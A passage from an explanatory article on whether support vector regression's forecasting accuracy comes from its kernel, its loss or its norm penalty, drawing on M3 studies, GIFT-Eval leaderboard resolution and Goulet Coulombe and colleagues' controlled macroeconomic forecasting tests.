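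The success of large pretrained models, such as a 200-million-parameter version of TimesFM on GIFT-Eval, can be consistent with the theory, because capacity depends on which functions a forecaster could have selected using the data at hand. A pretrained model that forecasts a new series without refitting is one fixed function, provided that its training data did not include that series or closely related ones. The simple bound for a single function then applies to its rolling one-step forecasts, whereas the bound for SVR needs a capacity term because SVR selects a function using the series itself.

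Sikder and Pillutla also calculated how small a difference each leaderboard can detect. GIFT-Eval's tasks come from only 28 datasets, so two top-ten entries typically have to differ by 6.8 places in average rank for the difference to be detectable. Neighbouring entries in the top ten are typically 0.91 apart, and detecting a gap that small would take about 48 times as many datasets, or more than 1,300. An article that tests SVR on one oil price or a handful of shares provides far less evidence for a general ranking than GIFT-Eval does. The M3 studies, which use 1,045 series, provide stronger evidence, although series from one collection may have a lot in common.

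In the same analysis, Sikder and Pillutla cut the history given to four pretrained models to 512 values and changed nothing else. The errors of two of the models rose by about 15 per cent, which is more than the 11.8 per cent that separates the top ten entries, though the uncertainty on the increase is large. If one method in an SVR study receives better lags than another, the inputs could therefore affect the results more than the choice of method does.

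### Changing only the loss

The natural control for SVR is kernel ridge regression, which has the same kernel and norm penalty but uses squared loss. Its forecast has an explicit formula,

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), with α = (K + λI)⁻¹y,

where K is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, I is the identity matrix and λ is the weight of the penalty. Gaussian process regression arrives at the same formula by treating λ as the variance of the noise. If SVR wins against this method with the same inputs and equally careful tuning, the reason must be its loss.

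The two M3 studies come close to this comparison, but their results conflict. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests with lagged inputs, the Gaussian process had the lower error, 9.47 per cent against 9.96 for SVR. Its average rank among the eight methods was also better, at 3.17 against 4.19, and the 95 per cent intervals for these ranks do not overlap. In Makridakis and colleagues' tests, SVR had the lower error, 8.88 per cent against 9.14. Neither study isolates the effect of the loss function, because the two methods were also tuned differently. Ahmed and colleagues chose the Gaussian process's settings according to how probable those settings made the training data, and chose SVR's by cross-validation. Makridakis and colleagues started the Gaussian process from a fixed noise variance of 0.001 but gave SVR an ε based on the estimated noise.

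Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020) noted in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* that SVR had forecast financial and economic series successfully, but that nobody had established whether this was due to the kernel or the loss. They designed a test to separate the two. Such controlled tests remain scarce, and theirs is the most informative one for the standard claim.

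They forecast five monthly US series: industrial production, unemployment, consumer prices, housing starts and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. For each series, they made forecasts 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months ahead for every month from 1980 to 2017, or 456 test months per horizon. They trained every model only on earlier data. Some models used only past values of the target, while others also used a few factors, which are weighted averages that summarise 134 economic indicators. The indicators and targets had been transformed to make them roughly stationary.

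Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compared the errors of SVR and kernel ridge regression for the same target, month and horizon. Both methods used a Gaussian kernel, the same inputs and the same two validation schemes. On average, SVR forecast worse. Because squared loss might have an unfair advantage when forecasts are judged by squared error, they repeated the analysis with absolute errors, and SVR's loss still made forecasts worse.

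Despite its average result, SVR did well on some targets. It gave the best forecasts of unemployment three months ahead, and its errors for inflation two years ahead were more than 20 per cent below those of a standard autoregression. But SVR's gains came mostly from its kernel. When SVR beat the autoregression, kernel ridge regression usually did slightly better still. For unemployment nine months ahead, linear SVR reduced the root mean squared error by 17 per cent and non-linear SVR by 13 per cent, and kernel ridge regression and random forests achieved similar reductions. Non-linear functions improved forecasts of all five series, by up to 23 per cent in terms of R², the share of a target's variance that the forecasts explain.

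SVR's loss made forecasts worse mainly during recessions. A likely reason is the cap on the coefficients, which limits the influence of an extreme month on the fit. This is useful if the month contains a recording error, but the extreme months of one recession may help to predict the next. The cap comes from the limited slope of SVR's loss. That limited slope also gave SVR a better bound than ridge regression when errors can be large, but in these tests it was associated with worse forecasts.

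The remaining difference between the methods is that SVR has an extra setting, ε. Choosing three settings by validation on a few hundred months is less reliable than choosing two, so the measured effect reflects the difficulty of tuning ε as well as the effect of the loss. A forecaster who uses SVR faces the same difficulty.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues also compared linear SVR with ordinary linear models. This comparison is closer to the one in the standard claim, because the models differ in the norm penalty as well as the loss. Once the number of lags and factors is fixed, least squares minimises training error alone, while SVR adds the norm penalty that is supposed to implement SRM. SVR was again worse on average. It forecast unemployment and the interest-rate gap better than the linear factor model in expansions, but did worse in recessions by a much larger margin.

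### Changing only the penalty

The same study contains a test in which the squared loss stays fixed and the penalty changes. For a linear model with weights βₖ, the penalty was

λ Σ (a|βₖ| + (1 − a)βₖ²).

Setting a = 0 gives ridge regression, which penalises the same squared norm as linear SVR. Setting a = 1 gives the lasso, which sets some weights to exactly zero and so drops those inputs. Values in between mix the two penalties. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues applied all three versions to the full set of indicators and to two sets of transformed inputs.

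On average, none of these penalties improved on the standard factor model, although some gave the best forecasts of industrial production one and three months ahead. The R² of sparse models could be up to 20 per cent worse. The factor model also limits capacity, by reducing 134 indicators to a few factors and using BIC or validation to choose how many to keep, so the comparison is between two ways of limiting capacity.

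A direct test of SRM in SVR would keep the kernel, ε and the inputs fixed and vary only C, which sets the weight of the norm penalty. If the penalty were the main source of SVR's accuracy, forecasts should be very sensitive to C. However, earlier work on tuning SVR argued that forecasts should not be very sensitive to C, and found that they were sensitive to ε and the kernel width. Ahmed and colleagues therefore fixed C and used validation to choose the other two.
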